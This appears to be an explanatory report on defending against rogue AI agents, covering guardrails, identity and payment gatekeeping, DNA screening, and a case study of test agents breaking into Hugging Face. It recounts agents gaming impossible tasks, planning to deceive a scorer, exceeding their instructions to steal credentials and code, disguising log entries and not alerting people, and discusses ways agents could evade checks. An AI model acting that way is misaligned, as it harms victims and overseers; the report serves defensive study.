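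A guardrail with goals of its own might approve a harmful action on purpose. Bengio and colleagues want to avoid this through two features of the training:

- The training data separate facts from claims. The system learns that "someone wrote X", and has to work out for itself how likely X is to be true. This should keep it from picking up human goals along with human text.
- The training never rewards the system for what happens after it gives an answer. It can predict that an answer would cause a panic, but gains nothing from causing or preventing one.

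Bengio and colleagues then derive an upper limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor. The limit is the largest share of dangerous predictors among randomly initialised ones that score equally well on the training objective, multiplied by the factor by which training could raise that share. For illustration, if the share were one in a million and the factor were 100, the chance would be at most one in 10,000. They argue that both the share and the factor are small but do not measure them. They also specify what the step that separates facts from claims must achieve, but provide no algorithm for it.

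The argument covers only danger from the predictor's own hidden goals. It leaves out honest mistakes, misuse by people and adversarial queries (questions worded to mislead the system). A gatekeeper should expect such queries, since a rogue agent would try to make its requests look harmless.

A guardrail usually sits between an agent and its tools, where the operator has to install it. An agent that has escaped from its operator will not submit its plans for approval. A guardrail run by a business the agent depends on could still affect it, but a cloud company sees only a request for servers and knows much less about the plan behind it.

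### What developers had built by late 2026

LawZero, the non-profit that Bengio founded in June 2025 to develop Scientist AI, does not appear to have published a test of a complete guardrail. Its staff said in *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (Patriquin, 2026) that the immediate goal was a tool to attach to existing models. LawZero (2026) announced in July that the chip company NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and evaluating core components at scale. In September Canada and Germany promised it C$300m, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*. LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, published in November.

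Other researchers have built simpler guardrails from ordinary language models. *OSGuard* (2026) describes one for agents that operate a computer. Before each action, the guardrail receives the user's instruction, the current screen and the proposed action. It labels the action as allowed, unrelated to the task or unsafe. If it blocks the action, it returns a short explanation, and the agent proposes a different action. This helps an honest agent that has misunderstood its task, but a hostile one could use the explanations to learn what the guardrail accepts.

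A threshold is useful only if the risk estimates are calibrated, meaning, for example, that about 2% of the requests rated at 2% risk are harmful. *ProbGuard* (2026) trains small guard models to produce calibrated estimates, using 3,000 harmful prompts, and evaluates them on three open models. Those prompts are requests to chatbots, so good results on them would not show that a guard model could judge an application for servers or a bank account.

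Defenders can also look for signs of harm inside the model. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) reports that some such monitors worked no better than watching what the model does, when both raised false alarms at the same rate. The equal rate makes the comparison fair, because almost any monitor will catch more harm if it can raise more alarms.

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) argues on theoretical grounds that a separate filter, even a Scientist AI, cannot reliably block every harmful prompt to a more powerful model. Bengio has said that the guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors, according to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*. The paper replies that people with such a capable and trustworthy system would have little reason to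 use the untrusted agent.

This objection is strong against a guardrail that has to judge any text on any subject. Gatekeepers at a bank or cloud company have an easier job. They can demand evidence from outside the request, such as a government-issued document, and they are useful even if they miss some attempts. The reply about redundancy also doesn't apply to them, because a cloud company did not choose to have a rogue agent as a customer.

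### Why most alarms are false

Rogue agents will probably make up a tiny share of any gatekeeper's applicants. Suppose a cloud company receives a million requests, 10 of them from rogue agents, and its screening catches 95% of the rogue requests but wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones.

The screening catches 9 or 10 of the rogue requests, but it also flags 1% of the 999,990 honest ones, which is about 10,000. Only about one flag in 1,050 therefore correctly identifies a rogue request. If each flag takes 10 minutes to review, reviewing them all takes about 1,670 hours, or roughly a year of one person's work. A reviewer who sees a thousand honest customers in a row may also start approving everyone.

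The company could refuse all 10,000 customers without reviewing them. This would cost $5m, at $500 for each honest customer. It would prevent about $9.5m of harm if a rogue agent causes $1m of damage on average, but less than $1m if the average is $100,000. Whether the same screening software is a good investment for a service therefore depends on how much harm a rogue agent could do with that service.

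A second check on the flagged customers is usually better. Suppose the company asks each of them for a video call, which 99% of honest customers pass and 90% of rogue agents fail. About 100 honest customers and 8 or 9 agents remain flagged, so about one in 13 of the remaining flags is correct. However, the share of rogue agents detected falls from 95% to about 86%. The calculation assumes that the two checks fail independently, but an agent with a convincing stolen identity might pass both.

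### Shared refusals

A rogue agent that one company refuses can apply to another. If each company independently misses 5% of rogue requests, an agent that applies to 20 companies has a 64% chance of being approved by at least one. Companies can reduce this chance by telling each other which applicants they have refused, as long as they can recognise the same applicant.

| Arrangement | Chance that at least one company admits the agent |
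|---|---|
| 20 companies, no sharing | 64% |
| Shared refusals, and each company recognises a refused applicant 80% of the time | 22% |
| Shared refusals, and companies always recognise a refused applicant | 5% |
| As above, but the agent has 20 identities that nobody can link | 64% |

If companies share their records of refused customers perfectly, an agent refused by one company can't get around the refusal by trying another under the same identity. The shared record therefore depends on reliable identity checks, and it does little if an agent can create a new identity in minutes.

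Sharing refusals can also help after a company has let the agent in by mistake. Without sharing, the agent has a 5% chance of getting in at the first attempt and a further 59% chance of getting in later, after at least one refusal. In the later cases, a company with access to shared records could find the earlier refusal and close the account.

When companies share a record of customers they have flagged, one company's false alarm can lead others to turn away an honest customer. Someone could also file false reports to shut out a competitor. The record therefore needs an appeal process and an expiry date for each entry.

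Using identical software at every company is not a substitute for sharing. If 20 companies make the same decision about each applicant, the agent has only a 5% chance of being accepted, but if it is accepted, it can use all 20.

### Checks by cloud providers

Amazon, Microsoft and Google have well over half of the world's cloud market, and hundreds of smaller companies share the rest. Most cloud companies check a payment card, an email address and often a phone number, mainly to avoid unpaid bills. Banks go further and establish who the customer is, through "know your customer" (KYC) checks.

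The US government proposed similar checks for the cloud on 29 January 2024. American cloud providers would have had to verify their customers' identities and make sure that their foreign resellers did the same, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*. The rule would also have let the Secretary of Commerce restrict service to particular foreign customers or whole countries. Providers would have had to report when foreign customers trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks, according to Mondaq. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security presented the rule as a way to keep foreign hackers off American cloud infrastructure.

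The public could comment until 29 April 2024, and companies would have had a year after a final rule to set up their checks. No final rule appears to have followed. Akin Gump's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on “Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities” and Artificial Intelligence* identifies two executive orders as the basis for the proposal. President Trump revoked one, President Biden's order on AI, in January 2025. The other, an order on cyberattacks from the end of Trump's first term, appears to remain in force, so the government could probably revive the identity checks without a new law.

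For now, American cloud companies must obey sanctions, but no general federal rule requires them to verify their customers' identities. China, by contrast, requires network operators to check users' real identities for many services.

The best evidence on whether such checks would stop an AI agent comes from testing agents. The AI Security Institute (AISI) developed *RepliBench*, a set of 86 tasks in 20 families. AISI divides what an agent needs to replicate into four abilities: obtaining its own weights, obtaining money or computing power, copying itself onto new machines, and staying there for long periods. Testing each ability separately shows where an agent would fail, without releasing an agent to see whether it replicates.

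In its first round, *RepliBench* tested five leading models and found no credible threat of self-replication. The models could rent servers from cloud companies and steal model weights that had only simple protection. Their main obstacles were passing KYC checks, which companies mostly don't have to make, and setting up copies that would keep running reliably.

That obstacle has probably become weaker. For its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI tested five top models in the third quarter of 2025 and found that several of the abilities were improving, though only in controlled, simplified settings. BABL AI's summary of the findings, *UK Report Warns Frontier AI Capabilities Are Advancing Faster Than Safety Safeguards*, lists passing identity checks among the tasks on which models had improved. Real checks may be much harder to pass than simplified ones, because companies can compare an application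 with years of past fraud. But the models in the incidents of summer 2026 were newer than those AISI tested, and a phone number requirement only delayed Claude Mythos 5.

Cloud checks also cover only rented computers, not machines that an agent has broken into or servers that companies own. Small providers may compete for customers by asking fewer questions, and resellers may not know who uses the capacity they sell.

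### Banks, stablecoins and payments by agents

Banks control access more strictly than suppliers of the other three resources do. American banks must verify each customer's identity, monitor transactions and report suspicious ones to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, part of the US Treasury. Most other countries have similar rules, because they follow the standards of the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that publicly lists countries with weak controls.

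American law also lets banks share information with one another about suspected money laundering, which can help them refuse the same customers. It forbids a bank to tell customers that it has reported them to the authorities. If a bank closes an agent's account, the agent may therefore not learn what made the bank suspicious.

An AI agent cannot legally open a bank account in its own name, so it needs a person's identity, a company, or somebody willing to open the account for it. If governments adopted Salib and Goldstein's proposal to let AI systems own property, banks would need a way to tell lawful AI customers from rogue ones.

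Stablecoins make it easier for a rogue AI agent to avoid the checks that banks carry out. A stablecoin is a digital token that its issuer promises to exchange for a fixed amount of ordinary money, usually one dollar. Any person or program can create a wallet to hold stablecoins without showing identification, and can send them to another wallet without a bank's approval. Exchanges that convert stablecoins into bank deposits usually have to identify their customers, but an agent that pays for servers directly in stablecoins may never need to convert them.

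The US GENIUS Act of July 2025, which takes effect by January 2027, puts American stablecoin issuers under the same anti-money-laundering law as banks. Issuers must be able to freeze tokens when a court or government agency lawfully orders it. Freezing can work even when the wallet's owner is unknown, but it happens after the payment and only once somebody has identified the right wallet.

Payment companies are building systems for AI agents that shop on a person's behalf. In Google's Agent Payments Protocol, the user signs a digital mandate that states what the agent may buy, so the seller can see that a person authorised the purchase. Another system, x402, introduced by the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, lets software pay for online services in stablecoins without opening an account. Mandates keep a person answerable for the payment, which may not be possible when the payer has no account.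 Governments could require mandates only for payments above a certain amount.

It is hard to tell how well checks on access to money work. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that authorities seized less than 1% of the criminal money passing through the financial system, which suggests that determined criminals usually get past these checks. However, the estimate doesn't measure how many people the checks discouraged, or how much laundering cost the rest. Criminals also have accomplices and experience that a newly escaped agent would lack.

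An agent that earned money from ordinary freelance work would be harder to notice than a drug gang, since its income would be small and come from a legitimate source. Anti-money-laundering rules mainly target crime, and an agent's payments may not look criminal until it has done harm.

### Proof of personhood and identifiers for AI agents

Governments issue passports, phone companies issue numbers, and large technology companies issue the accounts that people use to sign in to other services. A weakness at any of these issuers can spread to others, because having one credential often makes it easier to get another, as in the Mythos 5 incident.

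Legal requirements to prove identity vary by country and service. Many countries require identification to buy a SIM card, but the US and the UK do not. The EU requires its member states to offer citizens a digital identity wallet by the end of 2026, though citizens do not have to use it. Most websites are not legally required to check whether a new user is a person.

One possible answer is proof of personhood, a credential showing that its holder is a real person who has not already received one, ideally without revealing their identity. World, a company co-founded by Sam Altman of OpenAI, issues such credentials after scanning a person's irises. Regulators in several places, including Spain and Hong Kong, have ordered it to stop collecting the scans because of privacy concerns.

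These credentials would limit how many agents could open accounts, but would not keep every agent out. For 1,000 copies of an agent to each open an account as a different person, they would need credentials from 1,000 people. Some people would sell or lend theirs, so issuers would need to be able to cancel a credential that suddenly appears in hundreds of places.

The accuracy of an iris scan measures only how well the issuer recognises a returning person. How often an AI agent uses the credential afterwards matters more here, but no reliable figures for this seem to exist.

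Like a number plate, an AI agent's identifier lets a website find out who is responsible for the agent and whom to contact if it misbehaves. If the agent escapes, its operator can cancel the identifier, and every website that checks it can immediately refuse the agent.

A rogue agent could leave off its identifier and pretend to be a person. Identifiers are therefore most useful to services that admit only identified agents and verified people. Such a service would exclude people without a credential, many of whom would be poor, elderly or living under governments they have reason to fear. It seems reasonable to keep this requirement for dangerous or expensive services, such as renting large amounts of computing power, and not to apply it to reading the news or opening an email account.

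### DNA synthesis screening

Laboratories order synthetic DNA from companies that make it and post it to them. Before making an order, a careful company compares the requested sequence with those of dangerous viruses, bacteria and toxins, and checks whether the customer has a legitimate reason to want it. A human expert reviews doubtful cases.

Many of the largest DNA synthesis companies belong to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members agree to screen sequences and customers. The consortium estimates that its members have about 80% of the world's synthesis capacity.

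The American government has relied on its research funding to encourage screening. A framework published in 2024 told federally funded scientists to buy synthetic DNA only from companies that screen their orders. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the White House science office to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. The office missed the deadline, and federal law still appears to contain no general requirement for companies to screen. The government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for a way for DNA companies to share information about suspicious customers. This would address the problem that a customer refused by one company can now often go to a competitor that doesn't know about the refusal.

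The best-known test of DNA screening software appeared in *Science* in October 2025. Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues, many of them at Microsoft, used AI protein-design tools to produce tens of thousands of altered versions of 72 harmful proteins, changing each protein's sequence while trying to preserve its function. Screening programs that recognised the original proteins missed many of the altered versions.

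The researchers worked with the software's suppliers on a patch before publishing. The updated programs caught on average about 97% of the versions most likely to work. The researchers did the study entirely on computers, so nobody knows how many of the altered proteins would have been harmful. They also tested only the software, and staff at the companies may overlook a warning or skip screening altogether. In a separate 2024 test, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found that most of the companies they tried supplied material that careful screening should have stopped.

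Some companies do not screen orders, and some laboratories have equipment to make their own DNA, so screening does not cover every source. But unlike a cloud request, a DNA order requires somebody to receive the parcel and work with it in a laboratory. The company can ask for an institution's address and a named scientist, and telephone to confirm both. An AI agent would need a human helper or a laboratory that works to order, and either gives the defender another chance to refuse the request.

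### Whether gates are enough

An advantage of gates is that they work without anyone having to find the agent or understand its goals. A cloud company can refuse an applicant with no verifiable identity without knowing whether it wants to mine cryptocurrency or take over the world. Gates work continuously, and much of the money spent building them also protects against ordinary fraud. Gatekeepers do not need goals of their own, so a society could strengthen all four gates without adding another AI agent that might go wrong.

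Stolen accounts are a serious difficulty because the honest owner has already passed the identity check. Gatekeepers can reduce the damage by limiting spending and by checking again when an account's behaviour changes. If a small firm that normally rents two servers suddenly asks for 200, the cloud company can telephone the firm. An agent that stays within the account's usual limits would be harder to catch, but it would get less from each account.

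A human accomplice can pass almost any check, including an iris scan. Some accomplices will not know they are working for an AI, but those who do can be deterred by the threat of punishment. Each additional accomplice also increases the chance that someone will reveal the operation. Checks that force an agent to recruit people therefore slow it down and make it easier to detect, but do not stop it.

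Countries without checks are a harder problem. If 19 countries screen their cloud customers and one does not, an agent can still rent computing power in that one. The US proposal of 2024 would have partly addressed this through rules for foreign resellers and restrictions on particular countries. Governments also have some influence over the supply of advanced AI chips, which few companies make. But a government that profits from unscreened customers may resist, and establishing a complete set of checks would probably take many years.

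Access controls cannot take back what an agent already has. Suppose an agent has $60,000 and spends $2,000 a day on servers. Blocking all new income would not affect its operations for 30 days. Refusing to renew its server rentals works sooner, but only if the cloud company knows which customer is the agent. An agent running its own weights on hijacked machines may not need to rent servers at all.

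Gates alone are therefore enough against an agent that has just escaped, has few resources and cannot find helpers, but not against an established one. They are still useful against an established agent because each application leaves records, such as a phone number, a payment and a login time, that give investigators a starting point. They also slow the agent's growth, which matters a good deal when the harm rises with the number of copies.

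### Who updates the rules

An access control that never changes gets weaker as attackers learn how it works. Updating it takes judgement, even though applying it does not. In the case of DNA screening programs, people suspected that protein design tools might cause a problem, devised a test, wrote a patch and persuaded companies to install it.

It is unclear who is responsible for this work at most of the gates. Banks have regulators, inspectors and an international body that revises the standards. Cloud companies mostly decide for themselves. DNA companies share some standards through their consortium, but companies outside it may not follow them. A sensible minimum would be a named body in each industry that receives reports of failures, tests the gates regularly and can issue urgent updates.

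Gatekeepers are also slow to update their rules. If an agent discovers a weakness and tells its copies, they may all use it within hours, while a new rule may take months. Gatekeepers can agree on a temporary measure in advance. For example, cloud companies could hold all large orders from new customers for 48 hours while people investigate. This would annoy thousands of honest customers, so someone would need the authority to start the hold and would have to be responsible for ending it.

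An AI system could help by searching for weaknesses in the screening and drafting new rules. People should still approve the changes, because whoever can change the rules can grant access. A rogue agent might find it easier to persuade a company to loosen its screening than to get past it.

### How much agency gates need

A gatekeeper can approve, refuse or ask for more evidence. Its owners chose these options in advance, so it does not have to think of new ones, though the people who design and update the gate do.

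A gatekeeper also does not usually have to respond to the agent's moves during an attack. An identity check applies the same test to the agent's twentieth application as to its first, unless a shared record provides new evidence. Human reviewers can respond a little more, since they can ask unexpected questions. Once an agent adapts faster than the rules change, somebody has to study its behaviour and respond, which is an investigator's work.

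Many decisions have to be faster than people can manage, because a payment company may handle thousands of requests a second. An ordinary program or a non-agentic AI can make these decisions, since speed does not require goals. By the three questions, an AI agent is justified only if the rules themselves have to change within minutes. Even then, a prepared pause on risky requests could often give people time to change them.

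## Containing an intrusion and recovering from it: the Hugging Face case

When an AI agent breaks into computer systems, their owner has to limit what the agent can reach, remove it and restore normal operations. Organisations have long done this against human hackers, and in July 2026 two companies had to do it against AI agents.

The agents broke into Hugging Face during a test that OpenAI was running. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) is the company's first account of the intrusion, and OpenAI published a technical report in August. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the agents' conduct for the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

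### The incident response cycle

Many organisations plan for intrusions with a cycle from NIST's guide to incident response, SP 800-61. The 2012 edition had four stages:

- Preparation: the organisation trains a response team, sets up logging and decides who may shut a system down.
- Detection and analysis: staff notice signs of an intrusion and work out what the intruder did.
- Containment, eradication and recovery: staff stop the intruder from spreading, remove everything it left behind and return the systems to normal use.
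- Lessons learned, which the guide calls post-incident activity: staff review the incident and change their systems and plans.

Unplugging an infected computer contains an intruder but does not eradicate it. Eradication also requires staff to delete the intruder's software, cancel any passwords the intruder stole and close the weakness it used. If they find another infected computer while doing this, they go back to analysis.

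NIST withdrew the 2012 edition in April 2025. Its replacement, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* by Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues (2025), arranges the advice under the six functions of the NIST framework. CISO Insights' *Integrating Incident Response* explains that Govern, Identify and Protect cover preparation, while Detect, Respond and Recover cover the incident itself. The new edition makes improvement continuous and, according to RiskTemplate's *Incident Response* (2026), sets out principles rather than detailed procedures. The four older stages are still convenient for following a single incident.

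### Acting at once or watching first

A responder who finds an intruder has to decide when to cut it off. Doing so immediately limits the harm but also warns the intruder. If it has another way in that nobody has found, it can return and be more careful. Watching for longer may reveal the other ways in, but gives the intruder time to steal more data and spread further.

Suppose an intruder does $1m of harm a day, and responders need two more days to find all its footholds. Waiting costs $2m. If they act now and miss a foothold, the intruder returns and does another $5m of harm. Waiting is worthwhile only if the chance of missing a foothold is above 40%. If the intruder does $3m of harm a day, waiting costs $6m and is never worthwhile.

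Early containment is therefore more attractive when intruders move fast. At Hugging Face, the agents went from running commands on one machine to having administrator access across several clusters (groups of machines managed together) in under 13 hours. Watching them for two days before containing them could have allowed serious damage.

Waiting also helps only if responders use the time to investigate. OpenAI received an alert about its agents on 27 June and let the test continue, but did not discover until 5 July, after an internal service crashed, that the agents had administrator access to it.

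Responders have options between acting and watching. They can copy the logs first to preserve the evidence, protect the most valuable data, and prepare to close all the known footholds at the same time. They may also be able to make containment look like an ordinary fault. Wijk and colleagues found that when one agent lost access to Hugging Face, it guessed that the service was overloaded or under maintenance and decided to wait. A more suspicious intruder might have switched to another way in.

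### How the agents reached Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which a model must write a working attack on a piece of software. Each agent worked in an isolated environment without direct internet access and got the software packages it needed from a shared internal service. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities.

An unreleased research model, trained to be persistent, ran about 95% of the agents involved in the attack. GPT-5.6 Sol ran the rest.

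The dates below are in UTC and come mainly from OpenAI's report.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in a training run leaves a note for other agents in the package service. |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through the service. |
| 26 June | Agents gain administrator access to the service. |
| 27 June | An alert leads responders to the test. On-call staff advise that it need not stop. |
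| 4–7 July | The agents' activity crashes the service. OpenAI finds the administrator access, rebuilds the service and resumes its cyber tests. |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and set up a new message board. |
| 10 July | An agent finds 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and shares them. |
| 11 July | Agents obtain secrets from Hugging Face's servers at 04:38 and run commands there at 16:07. |
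| 12 July | Many agents stop at about 01:30. Others continue. |
| 13 July | Agents copy private source code. Hugging Face locks them out. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an intrusion by an unidentified AI agent system. |
| 19 July | OpenAI receives another alert at 12:03 and begins stopping the tests at 17:37. |
| 20 July | OpenAI learns that its agents were probably responsible. |
| 21 July | OpenAI says so publicly. |

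The agents got in by uploading datasets that Hugging Face's servers processed automatically. The files made the servers reveal their credentials and later run the agents' commands. The agents also took over a machine rented by a customer of the cloud company Modal and used it as a base.

Both companies had prepared poorly by using shared credentials. Many of OpenAI's test environments used the same credential for the package service, which helped the agents communicate and gain administrator access. At Hugging Face, a shared credential carried full administrator rights, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*.

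### Why about 700 agents took part

Roughly 1,200 agents used the message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. They were a small share of the tens of thousands of agents in the test, but more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack took part.

Most of the agents had started with a task they could not solve. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. The agents soon worked out how to produce the correct answers without doing the tasks, but they believed an automated scorer would read the record of their work and reject an answer obtained by cheating. They hoped Hugging Face held information about the scorer that would help them deceive it.

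OpenAI was not using such a scorer. The agents could have submitted their answers and passed, so the attack rested partly on a mistake.

OpenAI's report puts more emphasis on agents looking for solutions to steal. Wijk and colleagues had an AI system classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It classified around 60% as mainly seeking information about the scorer, and around 30% as mainly seeking solutions or other agents' records. Many agents had both motives, and the investigators did not have time to check the classifications in detail.

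Some agents also wanted to help their "peers", even at the risk of failing their own tasks. Many recognised that the attack was outside their instructions, but this rarely stopped them. One refused to take part. A few considered alerting a person, but none did. Defenders therefore cannot count on one of hundreds of copies of the same model to reveal the operation, as a human accomplice might.

### Detection and analysis at Hugging Face

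Hugging Face used a language model to separate security alerts that signalled real threats from the many harmless ones. Several signals together revealed the intrusion. The attack took place mostly over a weekend. The company later changed its alerts so that a serious one would reach a responder within minutes on any day, which suggests that serious alerts had previously taken longer.

Hugging Face then gave AI analysis agents the attackers' log of more than 17,000 events to establish what the attacking agents had done. The analysis agents reconstructed the order of events, listed the credentials the attackers had touched and separated real damage from decoys. The company says this took hours instead of days. Its later technical timeline, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, which staff checked against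 the company's own logs.

Hugging Face first tried to analyse the logs with leading commercial models over the internet. The models' safety filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands, and the filters could not distinguish a responder from an attacker. The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download), and ran it on its own computers. This also avoided sending the stolen credentials in the logs outside the company.

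Wijk and colleagues ran into the same obstacle when they used GPT-5.6 Sol to study the agents' records. OpenAI gave them access without the cyber filters, but a company under attack may not be able to arrange this in time. Hugging Face recommends choosing and testing a capable local model before an incident. AI providers could also approve response teams in advance for access with fewer restrictions, though criminals might pose as a response team to get it.

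The AI agents that Wijk and colleagues used for analysis missed data and invented differences between datasets, and the investigators did not notice some of these errors for a while. The investigators also could not rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, had misled them. Responders should therefore check the most important findings by hand, especially any finding that a system is clean.

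### What the agents accessed and what Hugging Face replaced

OpenAI's report lists the access that the agents gained:

- They ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers, which process datasets, and had full control of at least one underlying machine.
- They took credentials for cloud services, databases, the company's private network and its internal messaging.
- They downloaded four private code repositories.
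- They copied private data, including a 731 MB file from a user's account.

Hugging Face fixed the weaknesses in its dataset processing, rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced the affected credentials. It then began replacing other secrets as a precaution and added stricter controls on what could run in its clusters. It also contacted Modal so that the agents would lose their outside base, reported the intrusion to law enforcement and advised users to replace their access tokens.

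By 16 July the company had found no evidence that anyone had tampered with its public models or datasets, and had checked that its published software packages were clean.

### OpenAI's first clean-up and its discovery

OpenAI's first attempt to remove the agents' access, on 5 and 6 July, failed. Staff took the package service offline, revoked the agents' credentials, built a new copy of the service and reported the weakness to JFrog, the company that makes the software. But OpenAI then restarted the same kind of test, with the impossible tasks still in it, using a research model it had trained while the earlier message board and internet access existed. OpenAI later found that training had rewarded some of this behaviour. About 47 hours after the new copy went online, agents were on the internet again.

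Responders treated the incident mainly as a software fault. The leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or realise its importance. Fixing the service removed one route, but the model that had found it continued to run.

On 13 July the agents took over the package service again. This time they left a stolen key, and code that used it to create administrator credentials, in a part of the service that other agents could read. OpenAI had not yet noticed this takeover. On 19 July agents running a different model found the key and code and used them to regain administrator access. Other agents gained access to 956 stored secrets the same day.

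OpenAI did not yet know that it was connected to the Hugging Face intrusion. On 17 July it had contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its data were affected. On 20 July its responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. During its response and investigation, Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials and seen the address of OpenAI's package service. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI realised during this exchange that both companies were investigating the same incident.

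The second clean-up went much further. Responders disabled 311 repositories that the agents had used for messages, removed 22 administrator accounts and began rebuilding the whole cluster and its storage. They later removed the package service from the research environment. By 25 July OpenAI had stopped all training and use of the research model.

### What ended the attack

Hugging Face's staff detected the intrusion, worked out what had happened and locked out the remaining agents, all without knowing who the attacker was. Several agents noticed that their stolen credentials had stopped working, and one told the others that its line of attack was no longer viable.

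But most of the attack had already stopped. A large share of the agents stopped running at about 01:30 on 12 July, and the 11 most important coordinators had all stopped by early that day. Wijk and colleagues think that an outside process probably ended them, but do not know which one. OpenAI had not yet linked its tests to the attack, so this was presumably luck rather than defence.

The agents' narrow aim also helped. They were looking for information about a scorer and found nothing useful, so at least one important coordinator appears to have lost interest. They made no ransom demand, and one agent decided not to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines because of the ethical risk. A criminal group with the same access could have encrypted or sold the company's data. An agent trying to survive could have used the stolen cloud credentials to look for somewhere else to run.

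Locking the agents out of Hugging Face also did not stop those still running at OpenAI from attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure. The attacks continued until OpenAI staff ended the tests, which only OpenAI could do because the models were running on its computers. Hugging Face's success is therefore good evidence that a victim can remove AI agents from its own network, but weak evidence that it could keep out a persistent agent that nobody can switch off.

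### Eradicating an intruder that can copy itself

If the agents had copied their model's weights to machines elsewhere, ending the tests would not have been enough. Eradication would then have to cover:

- every running copy, and every stored copy of the weights from which someone or something could start another;
- every credential the intruder could have read, including keys that create new credentials;
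- every account, message and tool that it left for later use;
- the weakness that let it in.

The first requirement gets much harder to meet as the number of copies grows. If defenders have a 99% chance of finding each copy, they have a 95% chance of finding all of them when there are five, but only a 37% chance when there are 100. These figures assume that each search succeeds or fails independently. If all the copies hide in the same way, defenders may find all of them or none.

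Even if copies survived on other companies' machines, Hugging Face could complete the other three steps for its own network. A surviving copy would then have to break in again from the beginning.

### Evidence of a clean recovery

A company cannot prove that an intruder left nothing behind; it can only report where it looked and what it found. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach) points out that finding no unauthorised packages does not show that the attacker lacked the access to change packages. The agents in this case had some write access. They modified a private code repository and proposed a change, which was withdrawn before it reached production.

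Rebuilding a machine from a trusted copy is better evidence that the intruder is gone than searching it and finding nothing, because a rebuild also removes anything a search would miss. The company has to be sure that the copy predates the intrusion. It also has to replace the keys, or the intruder can use the old ones to get into the new machine.

Logs are useful evidence only if the intruder could not alter them. In at least 7% of the agent records that Wijk and colleagues examined, the agents had disguised some of their actions. The disguises the researchers found were small tests, but they could not rule out better ones. Organisations should keep a copy of their logs on a system that an intruder cannot reach from the network under attack.

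A period without suspicious activity also makes it less likely that the intruder still has access. Suppose responders think there is a 20% chance that a foothold remains, and that they would have a 10% chance of noticing it each day. After 30 quiet days, the chance that one remains falls to about 1%. If the intruder is mostly inactive and responders would have only a 1% chance of noticing the foothold each day, the chance falls only to about 16%. Responders can improve their chances of detecting an intruder by watching for attempts to use the cancelled credentials, since nobody has a legitimate reason to try them.

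### What OpenAI changed afterwards

OpenAI now monitors the written reasoning of more of its models during training and testing. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI says this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face.

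The company made this estimate itself, after it knew what to look for. Detection was also only part of the problem, because responders had already followed an alert to the right test on 27 June. The rule that staff should pause when in doubt may therefore matter more than the additional monitoring.

Other users of the package software also benefited. Willison (2026) notes that JFrog's release notes list eight vulnerabilities credited to OpenAI.

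### Agency at each stage

The table applies the three questions about agency to each part of the response. Containment, eradication and recovery have separate rows because their requirements differ.

| Stage | Must the defender choose unlisted actions? | Must it answer the intruder's moves? | Must it be faster than people? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Sometimes, when planning for a new threat | No | No |
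| Detection | Rarely | Rarely | Yes, when there are too many alerts to read |
| Analysis | Yes | Yes, if the intruder is still active | Sometimes |
| Containment | Often not, if staff have prepared | Yes | Yes, if the intruder spreads within minutes |
| Eradication | Yes | Yes, if any copy is still active | Depends on how fast it copies itself |
| Recovery | Rarely | No, once the intruder is gone | No |
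| Lessons learned | Yes | No | No |

A non-agentic AI that scores alerts is enough for detection. Analysis requires more initiative, because each discovery can change where to look next. Hugging Face used AI agents for this, but their job was to read logs, which does not require permission to change the company's systems.

Containment is the strongest candidate for automation. People were too slow to stop the agents from spreading through several clusters on the night of 11 July, though they were fast enough to lock out the remaining ones on 13 July. A prepared switch could have disconnected the first compromised machines without an AI agent choosing what to do. OpenAI is building a similar mechanism that would end its tests if staff do not answer an alert quickly. A defending AI agent would be more useful against an intruder that keeps finding ways around such switches, but it would need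 powerful credentials of its own, which an intruder could try to steal.

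## What detection, attribution, pursuit and takedown demand of a defender

OpenAI could shut down the agents that attacked Hugging Face because they ran on its computers. If nobody could shut an agent down in this way, defenders would have to notice it (detection), work out whether anyone controls it (attribution), follow it from machine to machine (pursuit) and disable its copies (takedown). These tasks need different amounts of agency, so a society could leave some of them mostly to software and keep others for people.

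### Detection

A detector estimates how likely signals such as logins, running programs, network traffic and purchases are to be hostile, and decides which ones should raise an alert. This gives people a list short enough to check. A scoring tool can do almost all of this, as Hugging Face's language model did when it sorted security alerts.

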